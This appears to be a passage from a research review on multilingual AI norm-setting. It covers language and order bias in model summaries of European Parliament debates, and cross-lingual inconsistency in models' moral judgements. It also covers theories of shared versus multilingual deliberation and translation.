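A model's summary can leave out or misreport a speaker, and may do so more often for some languages than others. Researchers tested this on 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers. Five models wrote English summaries of each debate, once from the original speeches in many languages and once from the Parliament's official English translations.

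The researchers first needed a way to tell whether a summary represented each speaker. Standard scores compare a summary with the whole debate, which can hide serious errors. In a toy example, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks this is a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's positions scored 0.72 on BERTScore, a common measure that compares the embeddings of the words in two texts, while a correct summary in different words scored only 0.62.

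So the researchers scored each speaker separately. They gave the summary to another model, Qwen3, and asked it to extract the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributed to that speaker. Software then compared this extract with the original speech, in its original language. Speakers the summary didn't mention scored zero. In the toy example, the correct paraphrase now scored slightly higher than the swapped version, at 0.56 compared with 0.50. Three human annotators checked Qwen3's extracts for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

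When someone spoke in the debate mattered more than which language they used. The table shows predicted scores from the researchers' statistical model for the first, a middle and the last speaker. A score of 1 is a perfect match. In the step-by-step method, the summarising model first extracts what each person said about the issues, then combines the extracts in stages.

| Model | Ordinary summary: first, middle, last | Step by step: first, middle, last |
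|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

Scores were more even when the models worked step by step, partly because the three larger models then gave early speakers less attention. Telling a model to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias toward early speakers.

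The order of contributions could easily put some languages at a disadvantage in a consultation. If organisers give a model a file sorted by language, all the contributions in some languages will fall in the middle, where most of these models represented speakers worst. Shuffling the file would spread the loss across languages but wouldn't reduce it.

The researchers sorted the Parliament's languages into four levels by the number of Wikipedia articles in each, as a rough guide to how much training data exists. Their results describe groups of languages and can't show how, say, Estonian compares with Latvian. Speakers of languages with fewer articles tended to have lower scores. With the two Claude models, speakers of other languages scored clearly lower than English speakers. For speeches in the middle of a debate, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 showed no detectable difference by language, because they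 represented so little of those speeches in any language.

The step-by-step method did little to narrow the language gap, except with Claude Haiku 4.5 on languages in the second of the four levels.

The gap remained when the models worked from official English translations, though the researchers had expected it to disappear. They suggest that the translations may already have lost information, perhaps because the Parliament sometimes translates through an intermediate language. This explanation is weaker for translations into English, since English is often the intermediate language.

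The fault may instead lie in the scoring, which used a small multilingual embedding model to compare English extracts with speeches in their original languages. If that model handles Estonian badly, an Estonian speaker will get a low score even when the summary is perfect, whichever version of the debate the summariser read. The researchers acknowledge the limits of such models and say they had few speeches in the smaller languages. They could check this by also scoring the extracts against the official English translations. Until someone does, the study is good evidence that order affects who gets represented, but weaker evidence that language does.

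It also found that most models represented left-of-centre parties more completely than other parties. Lerner and Yvon found that large parties of both left and right were translated better than outsider parties. A speaker from a small left-wing party might therefore be at a disadvantage in translation that the summary partly offsets. Organisers who tested only one of these steps could misjudge who is at a disadvantage overall.

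### When few people hold a view

Some of these problems would remain if everybody wrote in one language. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected opinions from people in the US on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. To score the summaries, they asked 4,500 other people to write their own opinion and then rate, among other things, how well a summary covered it. They trained a small model to predict such ratings.

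For each of two questions, the researchers asked 1,000 new participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Summaries were worse at covering the views of those who said yes. On tariffs, the gap reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.6 of a point on the human raters' five-point scale. On how AI changes people's lives, it was about 0.02. The researchers also used software to find unusual opinions and saw average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04 on the same questions. When they picked people at random instead, the difference was at most 0.002.

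The people whose opinions the software flagged as unusual were mostly not the people who thought they held a minority view, and fewer than 10% were in both groups. One participant said that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. The software flagged this as unusual, but the participant didn't think of it as a minority view. Others felt alone in their opinion even though many people had written something similar. Organisers therefore can't rely on participants to tell them which views a summary is likely to miss.

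The scores are only moderately reliable. The trained model's ratings correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model the researchers tested. The limited reliability matters most for small gaps, like the one of 0.02.

Although the study did not compare languages, its results suggest that a model summarising a multilingual consultation could omit rare views even after a perfect translation. For example, if only three participants in 100 distinguish *ta* from *mo*, the model may leave out that distinction.

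A bad translation could instead make the scores misleadingly high. Suppose the participant's objection to equal tutoring time becomes "The tutor should be fair" in English, and the summary reports that people want a fair tutor. Anyone who compares the summary with her translated answer will conclude that it represents her very well, because the translation made her sound like everyone else. Comparing the summary with her original answer, as in the Parliament study, makes the error more likely to be noticed, though an embedding score could still miss the difference between *mo* and "fair".

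### Searching before summarising

In a large consultation, organisers may give a model only some of the contributions. Software can search for those that seem relevant to a question and pass only these to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then cannot include anything the search missed in its answer.

*Towards Effective EU E-Participation* (Sprenkamp, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes AskThePublic, a prototype chatbot that answers questions using comments from the European Commission's Have Your Say website, where people respond to planned EU laws and policies. Controversial proposals can attract more than 1,000 comments in many languages, and the researchers note that the site has no built-in translation. AskThePublic turns each comment and the user's question into embeddings, then selects the comments whose embeddings are closest to the question's.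 OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then writes an answer in the language of the question.

Sprenkamp and colleagues report that the search favours comments in the language of the question, although they give no figures. This is probably because an embedding reflects a text's language as well as its subject. Suppose someone asks in German about electricity prices. A Finnish comment that answers well might score 0.55 for closeness to the question, while a German comment making the same point scores 0.62. If the search sends the model only the ten highest-scoring comments, and at least ten German ones score above 0.55, the model will not receive the Finnish one.

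Two officials could therefore ask the same question, one in German and one in Finnish, and get different accounts of what the public thinks. Both accounts would be fluent, and neither would show that the search had missed comments in other languages. Perfect translation by GPT-4o mini would not prevent this, because the search leaves those comments out before the model receives any text.

The researchers interviewed 11 people who tried the chatbot. Some valued getting answers in their own language, and one thought it would help parents and grandparents who don't speak much English. But all 11 questioned how it chose its sources. One received an answer based only on comments from Germany and Slovakia and couldn't see why Slovakia was included. Another wanted a wider spread of countries. These complaints are about countries rather than languages, so they don't show how often the preference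 for the question's language affected an answer.

AskThePublic let users check an answer against a list of the comments behind it, but didn't translate the list. Someone who asked in German and received a German summary of a Slovak comment would need to read Slovak to check the summary.

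## Do language models apply the same values in every language?

Models that translate, search and summarise contributions also make judgements about them, such as whether two criteria mean the same thing. OpenAI's Model Spec Ranker judged which answers best fitted the company's rules. Later, a model has to apply the agreed norm to users in every language it supports. If its moral judgement changes with the language, it could misjudge what participants said and treat users unequally under the same norm.

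This is cross-lingual inconsistency: a model gives different judgements or reasons when people put equivalent questions to it in different languages. Suppose the norm is "The tutor should divide its time fairly", and two pupils ask the tutor whether it was fair to spend twice as long with a classmate who was struggling. One asks in English, and the tutor says yes. The other asks in Hindi, and the tutor says no. Write *J*(*q*, *l*) for the model's verdict on question *q* in language *l*. The model is inconsistent when

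*J*(*q*, English) ≠ *J*(*q*, Hindi).

The definition doesn't say which verdict is better. A model that gives every pupil the same bad answer is perfectly consistent.

### Early tests

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl et al., 2022) tested models in Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese. Aksoy's review of early work, in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024), reports that Hämmerl and colleagues found moral biases that differed by language, but also that the models had trouble with negation and longer sentences. A model that overlooks "not" will seem to approve of things it would otherwise condemn, so some of these differences were probably reading errors. Aksoy also cites a 2024 study by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that a model's ethical reasoning changed with the language of the prompt.

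*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 19 models and 107 languages. In each scenario, a self-driving car with failed brakes has to hit one of two people or groups, such as a boy or an elderly man. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the scenarios from English. They compared the models' answers with about 40 million human answers to the same kind of question from the Moral Machine, an online experiment with participants in more than 200 countries.

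They measured six preferences, including how often a model saved people over pets and the young over the old. If *m* is the model's rate for one preference and *h* is the human rate, the overall gap is

√[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₆ − *h*₆)²],

which runs from 0 for a perfect match to about 2.45. Few models came close to human preferences, but most did no worse in languages with fewer speakers. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, had a gap of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. A model's best language for translation therefore need not be the one in which it judges most like people do.

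### Scores in six languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported a less even result. Its 2026 revision covers 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to reason step by step in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian or Spanish and then judge whether an action was permissible. The researchers compared the models' judgements with people's using F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

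Two of the four question sets came from English and one from Chinese. For the fourth, UniMoral, people had judged the dilemmas separately in each of the six languages. On these dilemmas, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On the Chinese set, English led according to the paper's summary, but in its detailed results Russian scored highest at 0.51, slightly ahead of English, Chinese and Spanish.

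Farid and colleagues argue that translation can't explain the English lead on UniMoral, because the benchmark is native to each language. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, list UniMoral among the benchmarks that translate English scenarios directly. If they are right, only the human judgements are native, and translation of the scenarios could still explain part of the lead.

Some of the low scores probably have little to do with morality. On yes-or-no questions about duties, Google's Gemma 4 26B scored 0.94 in English and 0.13 in Hindi. If yes and no are equally common, random guessing would score about 0.5 and always answering yes about 0.33. To score 0.13, a model would have to get most answers backwards or give answers that the scoring software can't read. The same model scored 0.93 in Hindi on questions about everyday wrongdoing, so it evidently understands the language. Results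 like this lower the Hindi average and make the models' values look more different across languages than they may be.

The researchers also used another model to sort the explanations given by Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B, which had the best average score, by ethical theory. Utilitarian reasoning, which weighs consequences, was the most common kind in five languages, but in Hindi the model appealed to duty more often. Farid and colleagues connect this with an emphasis on duty in South Asian cultures. However, Qwen's Hindi explanations were also shorter, and it scored 0.13 on the duty questions in Hindi, compared with 0.93 in English. The Hindi exception could therefore come from poor output in Hindi, which would make it weak evidence about Indian values.

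From 180 explanations, they derived five types of failure, which they call FAULT after the initials.

| Type | What changes with the language | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Framework misfit | The ethical theory the model relies on | Duty in Hindi, consequences in the other five |
| Asymmetric judgement | The verdict | The model permits an action in one language and rejects it in another |
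| Uneven reasoning | The order and weight of the steps | Hindi explanations stress principles early, English and Spanish ones weigh consequences later |
| Loss of moral signals | How much moral vocabulary the explanation contains | It drops sharply towards the end in Russian |
| Tilted values | Which values go with a verdict of "permissible" | Care does in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, but not in Hindi or Spanish |

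An asymmetric judgement affects users most directly because it changes the answer they get, while the other types might leave every verdict the same. The evidence for the last two types depends on a list of English moral words that the researchers translated into the other languages. If a Hindi explanation appeals to loyalty in a word with no counterpart on the English list, the method will record a weak signal or none, so the measurement itself would introduce a kind of flattening.

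### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

When a model is asked a question in Chinese and also reasons in Chinese, researchers can't tell whether the language of the question or the language of the reasoning changed its verdict. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two effects for English and Chinese. They gave nine models 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas rewritten in the same style. Each model judged every dilemma in an English and a Chinese version, reasoning about each version once in English and once in Chinese.

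The table gives the percentage of Reddit posters whom the models judged to be in the wrong. It lists the figures for Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and the average for all nine models, calculated from each model's published results.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Post in English | Ernie 54.9%, average 39.4% | Ernie 33.7%, average 38.2% |
| Post in Chinese | Ernie 57.4%, average 43.2% | Ernie 30.9%, average 32.2% |

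To find the effect of the reasoning language, compare the two columns within each row and average the sizes of the differences. For Ernie that is

½(|33.7 − 54.9| + |30.9 − 57.4|) = ½(21.2 + 26.5) ≈ 23.9 points.

Comparing the rows within each column gives the effect of the input language:

½(|57.4 − 54.9| + |30.9 − 33.7|) = ½(2.5 + 2.8) ≈ 2.7 points.

Ernie became much more lenient when it reasoned in Chinese, whichever language the post was in. Other models became harsher. Grok condemned 34.4% of posters when it read and reasoned in English, but 53.6% when it reasoned in Chinese about the same English posts. These opposite shifts partly cancel in the table's averages, so Li and colleagues calculated the size of each model's shift before averaging.

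They report that the reasoning language shifted the Reddit verdicts by 7.2 points and the input language by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3 points. Their published results for the individual models imply larger shifts on the Reddit posts (11.3 and 7.2), so the paper is inconsistent, but the reasoning language has the larger effect in both calculations.

Counting individual verdicts gives a different result, because changes in opposite directions no longer cancel out. By this count, the input language and the reasoning language mattered about equally for the Reddit posts. On the Chinese dilemmas, the input language mattered more for four of the nine models. It seems that reasoning in another language tends to push a model's verdicts in one direction, while reading in another language changes them in both directions. A user asking about her own case will care about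 both kinds of change equally.

Language may not be the only thing that differed between the conditions. For example, the researchers told models, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which also invites them to play a role. Telling them to apply English moral standards while answering in Chinese reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as English reasoning, and shorter explanations tended to come with more lenient verdicts. Some models also ignored the instruction to reason in English about Chinese text. When Li and colleagues included only the models that mostly followed it, the reasoning language had 1.6 times the effect of the input language on the Chinese dilemmas, compared with about twice for all models.

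The finding matters for norms because models often plan in English whatever language the user writes in, as the agent tests in the first section showed. A company could translate its norm into excellent Chinese and still get verdicts that depend on whether the model reasoned in Chinese.

Companies could require models to reason in the user's language, which would also let users check the reasons. When Lee and colleagues required this of Qwen3-4B, a small model, its score on moral dilemmas in six languages fell by 2.17 points out of 100. They then gave it a list of 37 considerations from philosophy and psychology, such as care and deontology, and trained it on examples of its own reasoning that had reached the right answer. After that, it scored about 2 points higher when reasoning in the user's language than the original model had with no language requirement, so the loss is avoidable, at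 least in a small model.

### Western answers in every language?

Studies disagree about how far a change of language moves a model away from Western views. Aksoy's review describes a 2023 study by Naous and colleagues, which found that models kept Western cultural biases even when prompted in Arabic. Farid and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. Mohammadi and colleagues compared models with global values surveys and found persistent gaps between Western and non-Western countries. Nair and colleagues tested ten languages and found that language significantly changed how models classified identical acts of helping.

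Both kinds of result can be true of one model. In an invented example, Americans rate the importance of obedience to parents at 2.0 out of 5 on average, Egyptians rate it at 4.0, and a model answers 1.8 in English and 2.7 in Arabic. The 0.9-point difference between the model's answers is large, but its Arabic answer is still closer to the American average than to the Egyptian one. Researchers will find strong variation if they compare the model's answers with each other, and a Western bias if they compare them with people's answers.

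Aksoy's study seems to reach conflicting conclusions about whether English differs from other languages. She gave four models a questionnaire on moral foundations in eight languages, 100 times in each. The questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality, so there are six scores, each from 1 to 5. She writes that English differs significantly from other languages in every model, but soon afterwards writes that most differences involving English are not significant.

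Her tables support the first statement. Llama 3.1's loyalty score, for example, was 3.96 in English and 1.89 in Chinese. The second statement appears to come from a test that pooled all four models, which can hide large differences between languages within a single model. The models' results often differed. GPT-3.5-Turbo's authority score was almost a point lower in Arabic than in English, while GPT-4o-mini's was about the same in both.

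Aksoy concludes that the models adapt to each language and do not impose English norms on the others. The scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo suggest a more mundane explanation for much of the variation.

| Foundation | English | Russian | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.92 | 4.99 | 3.90 | 3.60 |
| Equality | 2.99 | 3.14 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| Proportionality | 4.42 | 4.77 | 2.96 | 2.62 |
| Loyalty | 4.06 | 4.40 | 2.46 | 2.78 |
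| Authority | 3.68 | 4.49 | 2.43 | 2.72 |
| Purity | 3.18 | 3.92 | 2.74 | 2.83 |

The model gave all six foundations higher scores in Russian than in Spanish, by one to two points. Russian speakers are unlikely to value everything more, so the model probably just chooses the top of the scale more often in Russian, perhaps because of how options like "describes me fairly well" are translated. The order of the foundations changes much less. Care comes first and equality last in all four languages, and proportionality comes second in all but Arabic, where it falls to fifth. Proportionality's drop in Arabic looks more like a real difference in values than the generally higher scores in Russian do.

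Li and colleagues found something similar with newer models. Language changed how harshly the models judged, but their ranking of moral considerations by weight stayed nearly the same (an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order).

The equality items in Aksoy's questionnaire cover topics such as equal incomes, and the proportionality items are about whether people who work harder should earn more. There are no items about whether people should get what they need, so none of this shows whether a model can distinguish *ta* (equal shares) from *mo* (shares according to need).

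How much language matters also depends on the question. In the study by Li and colleagues, four of the nine models were about equally sensitive to input and reasoning language on the Reddit posts but more sensitive to input language on the Chinese dilemmas. Culture may not be the reason, because the two sets also differ in style and subject. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, a small study of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six European languages, Baluta (2026) found that answers differed most when she asked for creative writing or emotional support. Anyone who makes a general claim that models are Western, or that they adapt, should therefore specify which questions it covers.

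### Translated questions and reworded ones

Rewording a scenario may change a model's answer even within the same language. Jin and colleagues wrote five versions of each scenario and tested them on two Llama models in 14 languages. Two versions in the same language led to the same answer only 81% of the time.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, switching languages changed between 16% and 37% of verdicts, depending on the model. They used other models and longer stories, so one can't simply subtract Jin and colleagues' 19% from these figures. But the comparison suggests that ordinary sensitivity to wording could account for a good part of the difference between languages. A fair test would measure both on the same questions and count only the excess:

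language effect ≈ (disagreement between languages) − (disagreement between rewordings in one language).

A translation can also change the case being judged, for instance by reversing a speaker's stance. Smaller changes can affect whether someone seems to have behaved badly. In one of the Reddit posts, a sister-in-law lives at home while her mother pays many of her bills. The Chinese version says that she "lies flat" there, a slang phrase for giving up on effort, so a model could judge her more harshly in Chinese without applying different values. Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate and eight models, and the reasoning language again had about twice the effect of the input language (7.8 points versus 3.4). The choice of translator therefore doesn't explain the overall pattern, although it may explain individual verdicts.

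Faithful translation causes a different problem. Lee and colleagues point out that a story set at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's restaurant stays American in Korean. A model that applies American norms to the story may be reading it correctly. For their own test, the researchers had a model adapt English dilemmas to five other languages and their cultures, and native speakers corrected the results. In Korean, a story about Amazon might become one about Naver or Kakao.

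Adaptation makes the dilemmas more natural but the languages harder to compare. People may feel differently about Naver than about Amazon, so if a model judges the two companies differently, the reason could be the company rather than the language. Researchers have to choose between keeping the facts the same and keeping them equally familiar, and they should say which they chose when they report a difference between languages.

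### English inside the model

One possible reason models give Western answers is that they turn every question into something like English before choosing an answer. Researchers have looked for this with the logit lens. A language model processes text in layers and converts the numbers from its last layer into a choice of word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer to show what word the model would produce if it stopped there. Researchers used it to find the English equivalents in Llama 2's middle layers.

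The 2025 paper *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* found the same in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin for words that carry much of a sentence's meaning. The researchers also altered the models' internal numbers to steer what they wrote, which worked better when the alteration came from English text than from text in the language the model was using. This is better evidence than the logit lens alone because it shows the English-like representations affect the output.

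This evidence doesn't show that models flatten moral concepts. The logit lens can only report words in the model's vocabulary. Suppose a model reads *ta* and *mo*, and the nearest word to both in a middle layer is "fair". Write *h* for the list of numbers that represents a word in that layer. It is still possible that

*h*(*ta*) ≠ *h*(*mo*).

The model could then distinguish the two concepts and give the pupil the right answer, even though the researchers' method labels both "fair". To find out, they would have to test whether the difference between the two lists affects the model's answer. The experiments described here on English inside models didn't test moral terms in this way, and their results vary between models.

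English-like processing also can't be the whole explanation. If a model converted every question into the same English-like form before deciding, its verdicts would agree across languages unless it had misread something. Li and colleagues kept the story in one language and compared a model's verdicts when it reasoned in English and in Chinese. The verdicts differed in 19% of cases overall, but in only 3% of the quarter of cases where the English and Chinese reasoning were most alike. The written reasoning, or something that changes along with it, seems to affect the verdict. The researchers stress that they observed only the written reasoning, and that the computation behind it may be different.

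Farid and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo 2 32B, an open and mainly English model, for phrases that matched its moral explanations. Only about 3% of the words in its English explanations matched exactly, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer, including 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. But most of the ten pages that matched Arabic and Hindi answers most often were in English. A shared phrase doesn't prove that a page influenced the answer, but the language of most matches makes it less likely that the model simply translates English moral writing whenever it answers in another language.

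### Fault or adaptation

In one of the Reddit posts, a woman learns that her brother has a secret daughter and tells their parents. When one of the models read and reasoned in English, its verdict was that she was in the wrong because she had violated her brother's privacy. In Chinese, its verdict was that she was not in the wrong, because she had acted out of concern for family truth and responsibility. This case isn't typical, since Li and colleagues chose it because the verdict and the reasons changed so much. Many people would see the Chinese answer as a sensible response to what a Chinese reader is likely to value. Others would say that whether the woman wronged her brother can't depend on the language.

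Farid and colleagues call such differences failures, although they don't claim that any community has a single correct morality. Li and colleagues leave the choice to developers and regulators, since some uses of a model require consistency and others call for local adaptation. Baluta tries to judge each difference separately. When a prompt was ambiguous, Claude always declined to guess in German but picked one meaning in Spanish without saying so. She interprets this as following the habits of each language. She also found answers that read like a neutral template with no local content, which she counts as a shortcoming. She has spent 12 years assessing people's language skills, but no second assessor checked her judgements.

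Whether an AI norm requires the same behavior in every language depends partly on the norm. A rule that an assistant must be polite requires different behavior in Japanese and in Dutch, but a rule against helping a user deceive an elderly relative presumably doesn't. Even where a norm allows for local custom, the language of the prompt is a poor guide to which custom applies. Spanish is spoken in both Madrid and Lima, and a Hindi speaker may live in Leeds. If the verdict depends on language alone, a bilingual user can ask in both languages and keep the answer they prefer.

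Lee and colleagues' test includes cases where different answers in different languages can't be defended as respect for culture. It describes a character's values and asks what that character would find acceptable. In one case, a fire chief has taken publicly owned wood, and the character values both ethical public service and forgiving honest mistakes. The right answer is that this character would find punishing the chief neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable. The model's own values shouldn't affect its answer, just as they shouldn't when it applies a norm that other people have agreed on. Yet Qwen3-4B averaged 64 out of 100 in English, Chinese and Spanish and 53 in Korean, Hindi and Malay. The adapted stories may be harder in some languages, and much larger models may do better. But if a similar gap remained in a model that applied an agreed norm, speakers of some languages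 would get the wrong verdict more often.

Comparing a model's answers with the views of people who speak each language can help show whether other differences are adaptation to local opinion. Suppose 70% of English speakers and 40% of Hindi speakers think it fair for the tutor to spend longer with a struggling pupil. If the model approves in 70% of English conversations and 40% of Hindi ones, it is following local opinion. If those percentages are reversed, its answers vary just as much between languages but don't match the views of either group.

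The evidence so far is closer to the second case than to the first. On UniMoral, Farid and colleagues checked whether the models' choices reflected the values of the people who had judged each dilemma. Concern for care did not predict the models' choices in any of the six languages, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi no value did. Aksoy compared models with samples of 100 people per language. The models resembled people most closely in English and less closely in Arabic and Japanese. Aksoy's models are now old, and Farid and colleagues tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so both results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

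Some differences between languages can't be compared with human answers. Li and colleagues found that most models judged posts more leniently when they read and reasoned in Chinese, somewhat as people's judgements can shift in a second language. Chinese readers might also be more lenient about the same posts, but the only human verdicts come from Reddit users, a self-selected group who were harsher than 12 of the 13 models tested in English.

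A majority verdict can also hide disagreement among speakers of the same language. GPT-4o-mini always saved people over pets in the Moral Machine scenarios, and Jin and colleagues gave it a lower score for this because people don't always do so. If a tenth of Hindi speakers hold a view about fairness that depends on *mo*, a model that always gives the majority's answer will match most people but never reflect that view.

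Survey results don't establish that a model should copy people's answers. Jin and colleagues warn that the Moral Machine's answers describe people's preferences, including their biases, and are not guidance for how a system should act. On the whole, participants in that experiment preferred to save people of higher social status. A model that copied their preferences in every language would count as well adapted, even though it would value an executive's life above a homeless person's.

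## Which designs reduce the loss, and what do they cost?

An organiser who worries about translation could hold the whole consultation in English. Nobody would then need to check that two versions of a norm matched. Political theorists have debated this choice for years, mostly about the European Union, and many of their arguments also apply to AI norms.

### The case for a shared language

In *Europe's three language problems*, the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs describes how Romano Prodi, then president of the European Commission, took questions from pupils in a Brussels school canteen in 2001. When a Greek girl asked about the EU's language policy, Prodi replied in English that equality between the official languages was a fundamental principle. Almost everyone else who spoke also used English. Van Parijs defends both the principle and Prodi's choice of language.

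Van Parijs thinks that people who want everyone to understand them pick the language that the weakest listener knows best. He calls this the maximin rule. Write *c*(*p*, *l*) for how well person *p* knows language *l*. The speaker chooses the language with the highest value of

min *c*(*p*, *l*), taken over everyone present.

Suppose three listeners know French at levels 10, 9 and 2 out of 10, and English at levels 5, 6 and 5. Their average is higher in French, but the third listener would not be able to follow it, so the speaker uses English. Each choice like this gives people more reason to learn English and more practice in it, which makes speakers more likely to choose English next time.

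He welcomes this partly because good interpreters are expensive, so without a common language only wealthy and powerful people can easily deal with one another across borders. Associations of workers, patients or poor people need to organise internationally too. In Eurozine's *Let's take back our language*, he also argues that a democracy needs a common forum in which citizens can listen to one another, and he thinks this requires a shared language in addition to the national ones.

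A single shared language also works better than two. Van Parijs imagines two British, two French and two German people. If everyone learns either English or French as a second language, only a third of the possible groups of five share a language, and the full group of six doesn't. If the French and Germans learn English, any group can talk, and four people, instead of six, have to learn a language.

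This supports an English-only consultation less than it seems to, because the maximin rule takes the audience as given, whereas the organisers of a consultation on AI norms choose whom to include. A random sample of the world's adults would include many people who know no English, and probably no other language that the rest share. Van Parijs wants to change that by spreading English much more widely while letting communities protect their own languages, a position he summarises in *Lingua franca and linguistic territoriality* (2015). But in a 2022 review of Nils Ringe's book *The Language(s) of Politics*, he writes that even Europeans don't yet know English well enough for the EU to give up translation.

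### Replies on meaning and equal standing

In *Multilingual Parties and the Ethics of Partisanship*, Bonotti and Stojanović (2022) argue for political parties that work in several languages over parties that use a lingua franca. One of their arguments is that people who learned English later may assume that an English term matches one in their first language, so a group can agree on "fairness" while some members mean *ta* (equal shares) and others mean *mo* (shares according to need).

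Interpreters don't automatically solve this, since they may use "fair" for both. The argument shows that a shared language doesn't guarantee shared meanings, but a multilingual discussion does better only if people spend time explaining their terms. Bonotti and Stojanović think parties have time for this, but a 30-minute online session allows much less.

Bonotti and Stojanović's other main argument is about equal standing. Listeners may take people with foreign accents less seriously, and native speakers can exploit subtle differences in wording. Van Parijs accepts that native speakers have an unfair advantage. In *Tackling the Anglophones' free ride*, he proposes that people share the cost of a lingua franca in proportion to what they gain from it, so a native speaker and a learner who benefit equally should pay equally. Bonotti and Stojanović reply that compensation can't remove an accent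 or make someone persuasive in a second language. Their reply is convincing for spoken discussion. In typed discussion nobody hears an accent, but fluent writers still have an advantage.

They also think critics exaggerate the cost of translation. The Swiss Social Democrats spent 56,000 francs on translation and interpreting in 2017, or 3.5% of their budget, and the EU spends about 1% of its budget on them. But the Swiss party works in only two or three languages, and the EU's budget is very large. A small research group running a consultation in seven languages could easily spend a larger share.

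The two arrangements may have more similar effects than this dispute suggests. Van Parijs reports Ringe's finding that non-native English and interpreted speech resemble each other more than either resembles native speech. In conversations on similar topics, non-native speakers' sentences were about 25% shorter, and they repeated each word 5.3 times on average, compared with 4.5 for native speakers. Both arrangements make political language plainer and less emotional. Van Parijs welcomes the gentler tone, but a smaller vocabulary leaves fewer ways to express moral distinctions.

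Software has changed the cost of translation. Van Parijs once dismissed translation software as too stilted for real conversation. By 2022 he thought that better machine translation would lead people to rely more on translation and less on a shared language, though he expected both to survive. *How can we improve collective intelligence in a multilingual context?* (Way 2023) describes a European project that built 30 translation engines for live deliberation, covering both directions between every pair of six languages. Most of the engines did better than Google Translate in the team's own tests. Way still calls the technology hugely overhyped, because so few languages have enough training data.

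### Deliberating separately, then comparing

Organisers can postpone translation until each language group has worked out what it thinks. forum.lu's *Multilingual Deliberative Democracy* describes the legal scholar Adeno Addis's version of this, which he calls linguistic federalism. Each language community deliberates mainly in its own language, and an overarching forum connects them through a common language.

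In a consultation on the AI tutor, each group would discuss the question, agree on a norm in its own words, and then apply it to the same cases as the other groups, such as whether the tutor may give every pupil equal time when one has fallen behind. Bilingual analysts would compare the norms and the verdicts. If two groups' norms both translate as "be fair", but one group allows equal time and the other doesn't, the analysts know that the norms differ despite the shared translation.

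Meta's 2023 forum kept its language groups apart in this way but never brought them together, while the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders did both. The joint stage is harder to design. The forum.lu article objects that Addis never explains how a community should settle a dispute about the language of deliberation itself. His model also seems to work only where languages have their own territories and everybody accepts a common language, and a worldwide consultation meets neither condition.

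Separate language groups keep participants' wording intact, but nobody has to answer an objection from another group. Bonotti and Stojanović cite experiments in Belgium in which French and Dutch speakers deliberated better when they faced the other group. Separate groups may also work from different facts, since Verhasselt found in Luxembourg that members' sources of information often matched the languages they used. Two groups might then reach different verdicts about the tutor because they had read different things about education, even if their words for fairness meant exactly the same thing.

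### Drafting in several languages at once

If organisers write a question only in English, translators have to fit other languages around English distinctions. Organisers can avoid this by drafting the question in two or more languages together. One drafter per language starts from an agreed purpose, such as finding out whether people want equal tutoring time. The drafters each write a version and compare them. When the drafter whose language has *ta* and *mo* asks which one "fairly" means, the English drafter has to decide, and can change the English question too.

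Eurobarometer, the EU's public opinion survey, uses both English and French as source languages. The translation chapter of the *Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines* by Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016) warns that having more than one source language raises complex problems of equivalence, and limits its advice to surveys with only one. The work also grows quickly, since comparing every pair of versions takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* languages, or one comparison for two languages and 21 for seven.

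EU lawmaking offers indirect evidence that drafting with translation in mind helps. Every language version of an EU law has equal legal force, so lawyer-linguists join the drafting early to look for wording that won't translate. Van Parijs thinks this forces negotiators to clarify what they mean, and sometimes exposes political disagreements they could otherwise have left hidden. The drafting is nearly always in English, so this is weaker evidence for drafting in several languages at once.

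A cheaper version is advance translation, in which translators try translating a draft while its authors can still change it. The European Social Survey used this in its fifth round, as Dorer (2011) describes in the working paper *Advance translation in the 5th round of the European Social Survey*.

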